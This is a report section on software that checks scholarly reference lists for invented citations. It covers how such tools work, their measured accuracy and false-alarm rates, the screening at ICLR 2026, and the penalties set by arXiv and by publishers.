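A reference checker is software that looks up each citation in databases and flags those it can't find, so it doesn't depend on the author's memory or honesty. Most of these tools follow the same steps, and each step can go wrong.

1. The software finds the reference list in a file, usually a PDF, and extracts the text. A PDF records where letters sit on a page rather than where a reference starts and ends, so words can run together and two references can merge.
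2. It splits each reference into fields: title, authors, year, journal and DOI. Unusual formatting confuses it. One tool, HalRef, expects papers in the template of a particular group of language-technology conferences.
3. It searches for the reference in one or more databases, such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or OpenAlex, a free index of research. If the work is real but no database lists it, the search fails exactly as it would for a fake.
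4. It compares the closest record with the reference as written. The makers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Too little tolerance flags an abbreviated title, and too much accepts an invented paper whose title resembles a real one.
5. It reports a verdict, such as "verified", "mismatch" or "not found", and a person has to check everything that isn't verified.

Cabanac's phantom reference shows why the last step is necessary. A checker would probably find his preprint and flag the mismatched journal and DOI. It would give much the same result for a careless author who had read a whole preprint but typed the wrong journal.

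When Nature's journalists checked flagged papers by hand, they tried each citation's link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked through the archive of the journal that had supposedly published the work. Even this search sometimes failed for regional journals in languages other than English.

### How accurate are they?

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had first checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, dead DOIs and works that nobody could find. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

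| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 47% |

The best tools caught nearly every faulty reference, but about half of their flags were false alarms, even though almost a third of the references in the test set had something wrong. Real papers have far fewer faulty references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that biomedical papers in August 2025 had 27 fakes per 10,000 references. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 26 of those fakes and also flag about 5,000 real references. An editor would have to go through nearly 200 flags for each fake, and would probably stop long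 before the end.

That calculation is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the test was small, 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, and the documents may have been unusually hard to read. But it does show that a tool's catch rate alone is a poor measure of its usefulness. The false alarm rate determines whether anyone can use the tool on ordinary papers, and it depends as much on the database as on the software. HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three indexes, covering computing, physics and language technology, which probably explains why it missed so many problems.

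Commercial tools seem to do much better on false alarms, judging by the one large conference that has published numbers.

### Screening at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, worked with GPTZero to screen submissions for its 2026 meeting. Naddaf and Quill report that the software checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for human review. The problems included titles that matched no known publication, broken DOIs and works credited to researchers with no connection to them. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged citations. The organisers rejected any that contained invented references, but would not say how many they rejected.

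The software therefore flagged about 1.3% of citations, a small fraction of what the free tools flagged in the test by Badalova and Mayr. If a submission has around 40 references, 1,000 manuscripts would be about 6% of all submissions, close to the 5% of manuscripts in which the publisher Frontiers finds possible reference problems. Outsiders can't work out how many of the 9,000 flags were right without the number of rejections. They also can't tell how many fakes the software missed, because people checked only the citations it had flagged.

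Still, this is the clearest case of a field that moved from knowing about the problem to checking for it on a large scale, and it learned from its own papers. Badalova and Mayr note that GPTZero published more than 50 invented references from ICLR submissions in December 2025, and then 100 more from papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics checked the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 meeting and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent work, even though they had passed peer review.

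Conferences can do this more easily than courts or newspapers. Their submissions arrive together in one format, with references listed at the end, and the organisers lose nothing by rejecting a paper.

### Penalties at arXiv and the publishers

arXiv has chosen the harshest published penalty. According to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from an association of scholarly publishers, researchers whose submission contains invented references can't post on arXiv for a year. The ban requires "incontrovertible" evidence that they didn't check what a model had produced. An invented reference counts, and so does a chatbot's comment to its user that the authors forgot to delete.

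Unlike disclosure policies, arXiv's one-year ban doesn't depend on authors admitting they used AI, because it punishes the unchecked output. For a young researcher in a fast-moving field, a year without arXiv is a much bigger threat than a $3,000 penalty is to most lawyers. But a penalty deters only if authors expect someone to notice, and arXiv's moderators had been letting through more than three-quarters of invented references. It is too early to see an effect, and if the rate of invented references later falls while models improve, it will be hard to tell whether the ban was responsible.

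Publishers are more lenient and less consistent. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject such papers, but sometimes let authors correct errors that don't affect the findings or suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may raise minor problems with the author. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, now runs a commercial checker on submissions to all the journals it owns. Because publishers differ, an author rejected by a strict one can try another after removing the fake references or just hiding them better.

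### Tools and people that changed fields

Rules have hardly spread between professions, but some people who build checking tools have moved from one to another. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the list of court decisions, used that work to develop a reference checker called PelAIkan and has since started a project on academic papers. He is the most direct link so far between the lawyers' failures and science, because he learned what fabricated citations look like from court filings. But a supplier entering a second market doesn't show that journals are changing because of the lawyers. The link will matter for this question only if journals adopt what he builds.

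GPTZero, which became known in 2023 for software that teachers use to spot essays written by chatbots, now screens references for scientists. Its expertise from education carries over only partly. Badalova and Mayr point out that detectors of AI writing can't find invented references, because they judge a text's style without looking anything up. GPTZero had to build a different tool that searches the web and scholarly databases.

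Alison Johnston, the political scientist who rejected a quarter of one month's submissions, checks references with iThenticate, plagiarism software that her journal already had. The software looks for text that matches published work, and she examines references that match only in part or in odd ways. Cabanac, who had previously searched for fabricated papers, helped the French national research agency build a checker called bibCheck, which also warns the agency's scientists about retracted work.

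Professions can reuse each other's method of extracting citations, looking them up and comparing them with the record, but they have to change the database. A checker connected to case law, for example, would flag every scientific paper as missing.

### What a lookup can't find

How far a profession can copy the method depends on whether it has an index.

| Field | Where software can look | What it can't settle |
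|---|---|---|
| Scientific and medical publishing | Free indexes such as Crossref, PubMed and OpenAlex | Works outside the indexes, such as some books and small journals |
| Law | Westlaw and Lexis, by subscription, and free collections with gaps | Unpublished decisions that a collection lacks |
| Government and consulting | Scientific indexes and library catalogues | Internal documents and web pages that have disappeared |
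| Journalism | Published articles, books and transcripts of speeches | What someone said in an interview |
| Patient care | Scientific indexes, for assistants that cite papers | Whether a note matches the consultation, unless the hospital kept a recording |

Science has the best free indexes, which helps explain why so many of its researchers could build reference checkers within a year or so. Consultants and officials have little excuse for not checking their references, because most of what they cite is in the same indexes. A ministry could have run its report's references through a free tool and sorted out the false alarms in an afternoon. No index covers a reporter's interviews or a doctor's notes, so reporters and doctors have to apply the lesson from the courts by making a habit of going back to the person or the recording.

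Even with a perfect index, a lookup shows only that a source exists. Lawyers could go further than scientists and also search for each quotation, because legal databases hold whole decisions, while scientific indexes often hold only a title and an abstract. The Fifth Circuit has remarked that AI errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law, which suggests that lawyers need this check more than another search for nonexistent cases.

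Looking up a reference won't reveal that a real source has been misrepresented, and reference checkers may make this error more common. When the software flags an invented paper, the author can ask the chatbot for a real one on the same subject and cite it without reading it. The software will pass the new reference. A reader could have discovered the invented paper in a minute, but now has to read an article to find that it doesn't support the sentence that cites it.
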